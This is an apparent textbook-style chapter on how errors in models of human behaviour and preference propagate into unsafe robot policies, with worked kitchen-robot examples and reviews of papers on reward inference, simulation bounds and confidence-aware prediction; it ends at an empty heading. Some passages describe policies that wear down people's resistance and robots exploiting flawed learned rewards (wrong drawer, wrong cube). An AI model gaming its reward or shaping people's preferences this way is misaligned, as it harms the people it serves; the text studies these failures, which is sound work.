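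The kitchen robot needs this missing information. It may learn that people prefer it to keep its distance, but its choice of route depends on whether their disutility from a close pass is 2 or 5.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that she follows the Boltzmann rule and that her estimates of the rewards converge to the true values. An algorithm can then work out how much the rewards differ from how often she chooses each action. But the calculation requires a value for $\beta$, so the robot still has the problem it had with the 88%.

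### Preferences that the robot changes

In that research, the person's true preferences stay fixed while she discovers them. Preferences can also change, sometimes because of what the robot does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which extends the MDP with a set $\Theta$ of possible preferences and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each. The AI system's actions can influence which preferences the person has. The same event can be good under one reward function and bad under another.

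Suppose a close pass costs people 5, but they get used to the robot after 20 close passes and no longer mind. Over 100 deliveries, the total value of each route depends on which preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|
| Those people had at the start | 500 | 700 |
| Those they have at each delivery | 900 | 700 |
| Those they have at the end | 1,000 | 700 |

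If the designers count people's current or final preferences, policy search will select policies that wear down people's resistance. Counting initial preferences prevents this, but the robot would then keep taking the long route even if people had changed their minds for a good reason, such as learning that the robot was safe. Their behaviour may look the same whether they have come to like the robot or have only given up objecting.

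*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment for situations where a person's preferences can change. All of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically create an incentive for questionable influence in these situations.

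### Feedback that depends on the robot's current policy

Even if people's preferences stay fixed, their behaviour around a robot depends on what it is doing. The 88% comes from a robot that approached at a particular speed. If people keep their distance from a slower robot only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4, and at $\beta = 0.4$ a slow, close pass is only about 1 worse for them. Even if moving slowly reduced the task return by another 1, the short route would be worth 8, compared with 7 for the long one.

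A robot that has learned a cost of 5 for every close pass takes the long route each time, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate. Outdated data can also make a robot too bold, if people tolerated its earlier behaviour better than they would tolerate its present behaviour. Engineers therefore need new data whenever the robot's policy changes substantially, as in the crosswalk simulation by Mao and colleagues. This must include data on behaviour that the current policy avoids. Engineers can collect some of the new data safely by showing people clips from a simulator.

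### Whose values count

The 88% could describe one person who keeps her distance 88 times out of 100, or 100 people of whom 88 always keep their distance and 12 never do. If engineers fit one Boltzmann model to the whole group, it treats those 12 people's choices as errors. But they may have a good reason to stay close. For example, people with poor eyesight may want to hear where the robot is.

Pooled choices can also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 88 people out of 100 mildly prefer a close pass because their cup arrives sooner, a benefit of 0.5 to each. The other 12 find it frightening, a harm of 10 to each. The total benefit is 44 and the total harm is 120, so close passes do more harm than good. But if everyone chooses according to their preference, the choices give log-odds of 2 in favour of close passes, and the model learns that people like them.

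The robot could learn a separate model for each person, but it would still need a common scale for their rewards when one route affects several people. Alamdari and colleagues faced the same difficulty in choosing their caring coefficients. Under the Boltzmann rule, the robot can't infer this scale from behaviour alone, because a person would behave exactly as before if all her rewards doubled and her $\beta$ halved. It therefore can't tell whether a loss of 10 in reward to one person matters as much as a loss of 10 to another.

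Deciding which choices to treat as mistakes raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Designers who correct for what they consider a bias may therefore replace other people's values with their own. The people who share the kitchen with the robot have a strong claim to help decide whose judgement counts.

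## How an error in the human model becomes an unsafe policy

People will not fit these assumptions exactly, so designers need to know how much harm a small mismatch can cause. If the model is wrong about how people's values relate to their behaviour, the robot learns the wrong reward and then optimises it. If the model mispredicts their movements, the robot plans with the wrong transition probabilities and misjudges both the value and the danger of each route.

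### From a wrong behavioural model to a wrong reward

Suppose the robot terrifies the people in the kitchen, so that a close pass does them 10 units of harm. Engineers fit a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, which is correct when people are paying attention. But one time in ten, people are distracted and choose at random. They therefore allow a close pass about 5% of the time in the recordings, and the fitted harm is $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. The robot takes the short route because it appears to be worth 7.1, slightly more than the long route's 7. The short route's true value is 0, so an error of only five percentage points in modelling people's behaviour makes every delivery worth 7 less than it would be by the long route.

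*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) investigates how large such errors can become. An algorithm infers the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make a person's recorded actions most probable under an assumed human policy $\tilde\pi$. Her real policy is $\pi^*$ and her real parameters are $\theta^*$. The paper measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the two policies, and the error in the reward by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$.

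Hong and colleagues proved that a tiny model error can produce a very large reward error when actions are continuous, as when a person chooses exactly how far to stand from the robot. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm infers whether she prefers numbers near 0 or near 1. She prefers numbers near 0, but she also greatly overrates an interval around 1 that is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. If the only recorded choice falls inside that interval, the algorithm concludes that she prefers numbers near 1. The same construction works for any dataset and any assumed model. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to affect exactly the choices that were recorded.

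Their other main result is more encouraging. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

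The average on the left is over possible datasets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the true reward fits the recordings worse than the fitted reward does, but by no more than the KL divergence. Log-concavity makes the fit worsen by at least $\frac{c}{2}x^2$ at a distance $x$ from the fitted reward, so the true reward can't be far from it.

Some ordinary tasks violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid on which going up is the best move if $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have either a low or a high $\theta$.

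Even when the condition holds, $c$ can be very small. For the choice between a close pass and a distant one, with $\beta = 1$, it equals $P(\text{far}) \times P(\text{close})$ at the highest cost the engineers consider. If they consider costs up to 2, $2/c$ is about 19. If they consider costs up to 10, it is about 44,000, because people who mind that much almost always make the same choice, which reveals little about exactly how much they mind. For the distracted people in the kitchen, the KL divergence is 0.30, so the bound allows a squared error of about 13,000. The actual squared error is 50, and no two costs between 0 and 10 have a squared difference above 100, so the bound provides no information. (Distracted people violate log-concavity themselves, but with plenty of data the argument above needs it only for the assumed model.)

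A further bound covers people with false beliefs about what actions lead to. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest gap between the person's beliefs and the beliefs that the model attributes to her, added up over all the outcomes of an action. Hong and colleagues show that the average KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute value. With 4 actions, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $800 \times \Delta_P$. Under the same assumptions, the values of two actions can't differ by more than 20, which keeps the divergence below about 21 whatever the person believes. The bound is therefore uninformative once $\Delta_P$ exceeds 0.026, which happens if she misjudges a single probability by 1.3 percentage points. Part of the looseness is avoidable. The proof adds up an error over all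 four actions where the largest single error would do, and without that step the figure is 200.

### What the experiments found

The experiments gave much better results than the bounds guarantee. In an 8-by-4 grid world, simulated people could walk past lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The algorithm had to infer the value of the goal from their behavior. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed human policy and the real one.

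Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

They also recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and cloned a single policy from the combined recordings. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot into the clone. The algorithm located the pad more accurately as the model came closer to the clone, and no small mismatch caused a sudden large error.

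This is good evidence that the worst case is uncommon, but the test was favourable. The assumed model moved straight towards the true one, whereas engineers who improve a real model may correct one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Each experiment also inferred only one number, and a neural network that scores every step of a delivery can be wrong in many more ways.

### Why another analysis reached the opposite conclusion

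Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined, for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for measuring the distance between reward parameters. Parameter distance can mislead because doubling a reward moves its parameters a long way without changing any decision, while a reward of 0.01 for closeness and a penalty of 0.01 have almost the same parameter but lead to opposite behaviour.

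Their own measure, the STARC distance, compares how two rewards rank policies. It removes the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking, rescales the rest to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. The STARC distance is 0 for rewards with the same ranking and 1 for rewards with opposite rankings. A reward that ranks all policies as equally good is at distance 0.5 from any reward that doesn't. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

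No continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann rule, guarantees that a small change in behaviour means a small change in the reward as measured by the STARC distance. Someone who slightly likes closeness behaves almost exactly like someone who slightly dislikes it, but the STARC distance counts the difference as a complete reversal because it rescales the rewards. In the kitchen, getting such a weak preference backwards does people very little harm.

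Skalse and Abate's result about false beliefs is more serious. In one example, a step to the right on a slippery floor lands straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 for any of these moves. Another gets −1 for moving straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Each person's rewards for moving left are the negatives of their rewards for moving right. The two behave identically on the slippery floor, but on a firm floor, where every step goes straight, the first person goes right and the second goes left. An algorithm that wrongly assumes the floor is firm can therefore infer a reward that ranks policies backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the assumed dynamics can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one.

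The smaller the error in the dynamics, the more extreme these rewards have to be. If the assumed and real probabilities differ by 0.01, the reward must vary by at least 100 between outcomes to change an action's average reward by 1. The result still matters in practice because people do value some outcomes this way, such as a collision, which is rare and extremely bad.

Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a single reward fits best, and the reward in their experiments has only one unknown number, so there is nothing to shift from one outcome to another. Their results describe the average error when designers already know the form of the reward. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all rewards, and they point out that a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail their test. A designer who can list the few things people might object to is closer to Hong and colleagues'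 situation, while one who trains a large network on recordings is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

A more recent paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a more optimistic result. It shows that if a person behaves exactly as the assumed rule predicts for some reward close to her real one, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as that nearby reward does. Skalse and Abate had already proved that the Boltzmann rule is robust to errors of this kind and no others. The distracted people in the kitchen do not meet this condition, because the reward that explains their behaviour has a cost of 2.9 where the true cost is 10.

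### Accurate on average, wrong where the robot goes

Engineers usually judge a learned reward by its error on recorded data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that low error on this data does not guarantee low regret. The error is averaged over the recorded behaviour, and policy search then changes that behaviour.

For instance, suppose the robot reaches over somebody's shoulder in one of every thousand recorded kitchen deliveries. The true reward for this manoeuvre is −10, but its learned reward is 12, and every other score is exactly right. The average error is only $22/1000 = 0.022$. But if the best option has a true reward of 7, a robot that maximises the learned reward will reach over somebody's shoulder every time, with a regret of 17.

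In a choice like this one, if the average error is $\epsilon$ and every option makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, the regret can't exceed $\epsilon / p$. To guarantee a regret below 1 in the example, the engineers would need an average error below 0.001. The bound guarantees nothing for manoeuvres that never appear in the recordings, and a policy search is likely to try some.

High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models that predicted more than 99% of held-out preferences correctly sometimes produced poor policies. The learned rewards consistently scored those policies above the ones trained on the true reward, so the failures came from errors in the learned reward rather than from the search for a policy that maximized it.

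### From a wrong prediction to a wrong value

Now suppose the reward is right and the forecast of people's movements is wrong. The planner averages over the person's possible actions, so the error in its transition function is

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a_R) - T(s' \mid s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H}\big(\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s) - \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\big)\,T(s' \mid s, a_R, a_H).$$

Taking absolute values and adding up over all next states gives

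$$\sum_{s'}\big|\hat T(s' \mid s, a_R) - T(s' \mid s, a_R)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{a_H}\big|\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s) - \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\big|,$$

because for each of her actions the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. So if the robot has the physics right, the transition error is no larger than the error in the human policy. It is smaller when some of her actions lead to the same result, as when the robot is too far away for her movements to matter.

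Suppose the short route in the kitchen has a reward of 10 if the person doesn't turn into the robot's path, and −50 if she does, because they collide. The true probability that she turns is 0.1, but the model's estimate is 0.02.

| | In the model | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she turns | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Value of the short route | 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 9 | 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5 |
| Value of the long route | 7 | 7 |
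| Limit of 0.05 on collision probability | Met | Broken |

The robot takes the short route and earns 2 less reward on average than it would on the long one. Over a thousand deliveries, there are 100 collisions instead of the 20 the designers expected. The safety limit doesn't help, because the robot uses the same false probability to check whether the route meets it.

The two routes are equally good when the chance of turning is 0.06. A model that predicted 0.07 would also be wrong, but the robot would still take the long route and nobody would be hurt. The opposite mistake, predicting 0.10 when the true chance is 0.02, loses the same 2 per delivery but makes the robot too cautious.

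### How prediction errors add up

A delivery takes many steps, and the model can be wrong at each of them. The standard result about this is the simulation lemma. If the model's rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_R$, its transition probabilities by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total for each state and action, and all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then for any policy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

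*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma with these constants. The 2 appears because $\epsilon_T$ counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. In the kitchen, only 0.08 of the probability is misplaced, so $\epsilon_T = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16$. Multiplying 0.08 by the 50 at stake gives 4, the gap between the apparent value of 9 and the real value of 5. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the stakes double, which cancels the 2. The lemma also applies to a safety limit, with the cost in place of the reward.

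Over long periods, the lemma greatly exaggerates. With $\epsilon_T = 0.16$, accurate rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows an error of 792, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to a proof that lets the model misplace a fresh 8% of the probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. If $q = \epsilon_T/2$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step, the real and predicted distributions still overlap by at least $(1-q)^t$ after $t$ steps. From this overlap Lobel and Parr derive a tighter bound, which is equivalent to

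$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma q + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma q)}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. This gives 89 instead of 792, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it gives 4.2 instead of 7.2.

No tighter bound is possible from the same information. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it, in which one process stays in a good state forever and another has a small chance at each step of dropping permanently into a worthless one. The same error arises when a robot's model overlooks an 8% chance per step of an irreversible accident. The model can then overestimate the policy's value by 89 out of a possible 100, even though it predicts the next step correctly 92% of the time.

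These bounds limit the difference between the predicted and real values of a single policy. The regret of the policy that looks best in the model can be twice the bound, because the model may overestimate that policy's value and underestimate the value of the policy that is actually best. In the kitchen example, the doubled bound is 8 and the actual regret is 2.

How strongly the robot reacts to what it sees also matters. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the two sources of error for robots with smooth, deterministic dynamics. The reward error enters with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, as before. The dynamics error has the factor

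$$\frac{\gamma L_r (1 + L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1 - \gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi)\big)},$$

where $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ measure how sharply the reward, the robot's actions and the next state respond to small differences. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = 1$, the factor is 16 for a robot that ignores its surroundings ($L_\pi = 0$) and 180 for one with $L_\pi = 1$. A robot that responds to every small movement of the person at the counter is therefore more exposed to mistakes about where she will be, although it may need those responses to avoid her.

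For safety limits, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, worked out how much margin a search needs when it uses a learned model. They assume that the current policy's real cost is known. The predicted change in cost under a new policy can then be wrong by about

$$\frac{4\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon_\pi \epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi \epsilon_m\big)\Big],$$

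where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, $\epsilon_m$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces, and $\delta$ is the largest one-step discrepancy in its cost estimates. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.05$, the margin is $0.9\delta$ for a perfect model and $3.9\delta$ for one that misplaces 8%.

If the policy stays the same, the margin is zero however bad the model is, because engineers can measure the cost directly. When people are present, changing the policy may also increase $\epsilon_m$, because they may react to the new behaviour in ways nobody has recorded. Zanger and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated walking robots without people. They replaced the worst-case errors with averages because the worst case is impossible to compute in practice.

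### Why search makes errors worse

A policy search compares many candidate policies and keeps the one that looks best, so it favours policies whose value the model overestimates or whose danger it underestimates.

A robot chooses among ten routes that all have a true cost of 5. Its estimate for each is right on average, but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages about $5 - 1.54 \times 2 \approx 1.9$. With a hundred routes, it averages about zero. This bias comes entirely from choosing the route with the lowest estimate.

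*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions and showed that, on average, the chosen option turns out worse than estimated. The effect is larger when the options' true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average shortfall of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. A robot is therefore most at risk when it chooses between many similar manoeuvres, as when fine-tuning its path through a room.

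The same selection can make the robot violate a safety limit. Suppose the designers allow a cost of at most 2, so all ten routes should be forbidden. Each route has a 7% chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 50%, and with a hundred routes it is 99.9%. If the forbidden routes are also the quickest, the robot will take one that appears to meet the limit.

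Errors in a human model are rarely independent, because the same wrong assumption about people affects the estimates for every route. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all ten routes, the selection effect halves, and the lowest estimate is 3.5. But all the estimates may then be too low, and comparing them won't reveal that.

Testing the model more carefully may not reveal the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that predicted gains can be illusory even when the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and even when policies are evaluated with a second model trained on separate data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that most corrections only make the estimate less biased and do not find a better policy if the chosen one is poor.

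### Over-optimised rewards on real robots

Recent experiments with robot arms show the effect with learned rewards. Many roboticists now train robots with a surrogate reward from a vision-language model, which replaces a person in scoring how well a video of the robot matches the instruction. These models make odd mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was still holding an object above the towel where it was supposed to place it, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

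In *Robometer* (2026), a robot learned from such scores. Its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 55% when trained with a RoboReward model, and to 85% when trained with the Robometer model. RoboReward had often given the highest score for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object, and training reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, RoboReward brought no improvement, while Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%.

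Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. Some training runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and others used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot succeeded, and the share in which it failed and opened a different drawer.

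| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on true completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a failure that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. The overall accuracy obscured this problem because in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. An engineer who watched only the success rate would also have missed the problem, because that rate looked good.

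Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a high score $r$ but penalises departures from the original policy $\pi_0$. The ideal outcome of such training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\alpha},$$

where $\tau$ is one attempt and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. When training changes the policy only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore turned useless attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though the reward model ranked the successes slightly higher.

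Under stronger optimisation, the robot learns whichever behaviour scores highest. In some runs with a simpler training method, wrong-drawer failures scored highest, and the success rate fell as the robot learned to produce them. In another task, stacking a red cube on a block, training on Robometer's score raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one of three cube arrangements. The same reward eliminated the mistake in the other two, so an engineer who tested only one of those would have missed the problem.

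These experiments measure how search exploits an error, but they don't estimate injuries, because opening the wrong drawer hurts nobody. The mechanism doesn't depend on the task, so if a model of people's comfort gives a high score to a manoeuvre that frightens them, training will make that manoeuvre more common.

### What an error breaks in each place

Designers can limit some of this damage by choosing where to put the human model. Safe explicable policy search, for example, keeps it in the objective, so errors in the model don't change the safety limits. The table compares the three places, assuming everything except the human model is correct.

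| Place of the human model | What an error breaks | What stays correct | What makes it worse | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | The estimates of both return and cost | The written reward and limits, though the robot checks them with false probabilities | Long tasks, and policies that react sharply to people | The short route looks worth 9 with a collision risk of 0.02, but is worth 5 with a risk of 0.10 |
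| Objective | The goal that the robot pursues | The limits and the estimates of cost, though the robot may use up the whole allowance | Behaviour that is rare in the training data, and strong optimisation | A fear that costs people 10 looks like a cost of 2.9, so the robot passes close |
| Constraints | The set of permitted policies | The ranking of policies by task return | Many similar candidates whose true cost is just over the limit | A route with a true cost of 5 passes a limit of 2, or a harmless route fails it and nobody gets a cup |

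## Noticing that the human model is wrong and limiting the harm

A robot can often detect during operation that its model of a person is wrong, because the person does things that are unlikely under the model. It can then plan more cautiously, ignore behavior it can't interpret, or ask the person what they want. But the robot will miss some errors this way and notice others too late, so designers also use safeguards that depend less on the learned model.

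### Using surprise to measure confidence

In a Boltzmann model, $\beta$ usually describes how reliably the person picks the best action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses it to measure how well the model explains her behavior. If she walks straight to a goal the robot knows about, a high $\beta$ fits her steps best. If she walks around a coffee spill the robot can't see, a low $\beta$ fits best, because her steps look random to the robot even though she has a good reason for them.

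The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After each of her actions, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} \hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s; \beta')\, b_t(\beta')}.$$

Suppose a person is crossing the kitchen to the sink. At each step she can go straight on, turn left or turn right, and the robot's model assigns going straight a value 2 higher than turning either way. The robot considers only two values of $\beta$. If $\beta = 2$, she goes straight with probability 0.965 and turns each way with probability 0.018. If $\beta = 0$, all three have probability 0.333. The robot initially assigns probability 0.95 to $\beta = 2$. It plans to pass on her left, where a left turn would cause a collision, and the designers allow a collision probability of at most 0.05.

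| What she has just done | Probability that $\beta = 2$ | Probability that she turns left next | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.03 | Pass |
| Turned right to avoid a puddle | 0.50 | 0.17 | Wait |
| Gone straight | 0.74 | 0.10 | Wait |
| Gone straight again | 0.89 | 0.051 | Wait |
| Gone straight a third time | 0.96 | 0.03 | Pass |

The right turn is 19 times as likely under $\beta = 0$ as under $\beta = 2$, so seeing it cancels the robot's initial confidence in $\beta = 2$. A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 2 would have estimated the risk at 0.018 throughout and passed her just after she swerved.

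A long period of predictable behaviour can make the robot too slow to revise its estimate of $\beta$. If the person had taken ten straight steps before turning, the robot would still have assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to $\beta = 2$. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly towards equality, which gives older observations less weight.

The robot predicts several steps ahead by applying the model repeatedly, which gives a probability for each place the person could be at each future moment. When $\beta$ is low, these probabilities spread out. The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. Because a quadcopter can't follow a planned path exactly, the planner checks a box around each planned position. A method called FaSTrack calculates the box's size in advance from the strongest disturbance,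 such as wind, that the designers expect.

### What the safety certificate assumes

Fisac and colleagues call the result a probabilistic safety certificate. It assumes that disturbances stay within the expected range, that some mixture of the $\beta$ values describes the person's movements well, and that she doesn't react to the robot.

The calculation can also understate the risk, because it replaces the probability of a collision anywhere on the path with the highest probability at any single moment. If each of ten moments has a 1% risk, the planner assigns the whole path a 1% risk, although the true figure could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that the robot can correct an underestimate by replanning. That works only if the robot can still get out of the way. In their example, the person walks at about 1 metre per second, faster than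 the quadcopter, which flies at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, which they replayed while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal. They compared a robot that updated $\beta$ with robots that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots performed about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the others came closer to the person, and it also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the robot's list of goals, all three kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

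Surprisingly, the robot that always made very uncertain predictions also came too close to people. One possible reason is that such predictions spread the probability so thinly that few places exceed the 1% threshold. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the test area, a square with 3.66-metre sides, the chance that they are in a particular 0.3-metre square is only 0.7%, before the planner adds its margin for tracking errors. The walkers were also recorded and couldn't react to the quadcopter, so the comparison doesn't show how people would behave around one that keeps changing course.

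Earlier systems of this kind predicted slowly, which forced robots to move slowly and limited demonstrations to two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) draws many random future paths for each person and processes them in parallel on a graphics processor. This produces 125 predictions per second, about 300 times the speed of an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and the researchers used it to steer a real robot among several people. But their example planner adds a large penalty only when the collision probability reaches 10%, a much looser standard than a 1% limit, so faster prediction doesn't necessarily make the robot safer.

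### Testing whether any reward explains a correction

Surprise can also reveal a problem with a learned reward. When a person corrects a robot, an ordinary learning algorithm moves towards the candidate reward that best explains the correction, even if none explains it well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates $\beta$ together with the reward weights $\theta$. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate $\theta$, the robot treats the person's behaviour as unexplained. The paper fixes the length of $\theta$ at 1 so that values of $\beta$ can be compared between candidates.

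For a physical push, the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so they use a simpler estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}.$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot measures, $k$ is the number of directions in which she can push, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. A push that changes those features inefficiently probably has a purpose they don't capture.

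Suppose the robot measures only the height of the cup above the table, with $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. A person pushes the arm down with a force of 3 and accidentally sideways with a force of 0.5. Her push has a squared size of 9.25, and the smallest push with the same effect on the cup's height has a squared size of 9, so $\hat\beta = 4$. If she instead pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 4 to get the arm away from her body, $\hat\beta$ is only 0.06, because the robot doesn't measure its distance from her and so treats most of her effort as wasted.

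The robot compares $\hat\beta$ with labelled examples to estimate the probability $p$ that the correction concerns something it measures. It then changes its cost weights by roughly

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{corrected}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features of each path and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. At $p = 1$ this is ordinary learning from corrections, and at $p = 0$ the robot keeps its old reward.

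Twelve people tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup in four tasks. The robot measured the feature that participants had to correct in only two of the tasks. When it didn't measure the feature, the robot that estimated $\beta$ had significantly lower regret than one that learned fully from every correction ($p = 0.001$). When it did, their regret didn't differ significantly ($p = 0.9991$). Participants noticed less unintended learning ($p = 0.0046$), but they didn't feel that the robot understood the task better. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person wanted.

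Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction should ask about it when working jointly with a person, and may discard it when doing its own task close to her. Discarding a correction is risky if it concerns her safety. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, describes a person who pushes the robot away because she wants it to keep its distance from her, but the robot doesn't measure that distance. If it discards her push, it will come just as close again. Milli and colleagues recommend that a robot keep obeying orders that its model can't explain, and the same rule would be safer here. The robot could keep the extra distance for the rest of the task without inferring anything about her reward.

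The test can also miss an error when the missing feature is correlated with one the robot measures. In another experiment, twelve people showed the robot arm how to carry a cup away from their bodies. The robot measured its distance from a laptop, but not from the person. When demonstrations began at one position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every candidate reward. When they began at another, some people's paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all twelve demonstrations reduced its confidence because other people had ignored the laptop.

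A more flexible reward model makes this problem worse because it can fit almost any single correction. Engineers then need many varied corrections to discover that no reward fits them all. Even a correct warning doesn't identify the cause, because $\beta$ also falls when the robot has the right features but people don't follow the Boltzmann rule.

### Planning for everything she could do

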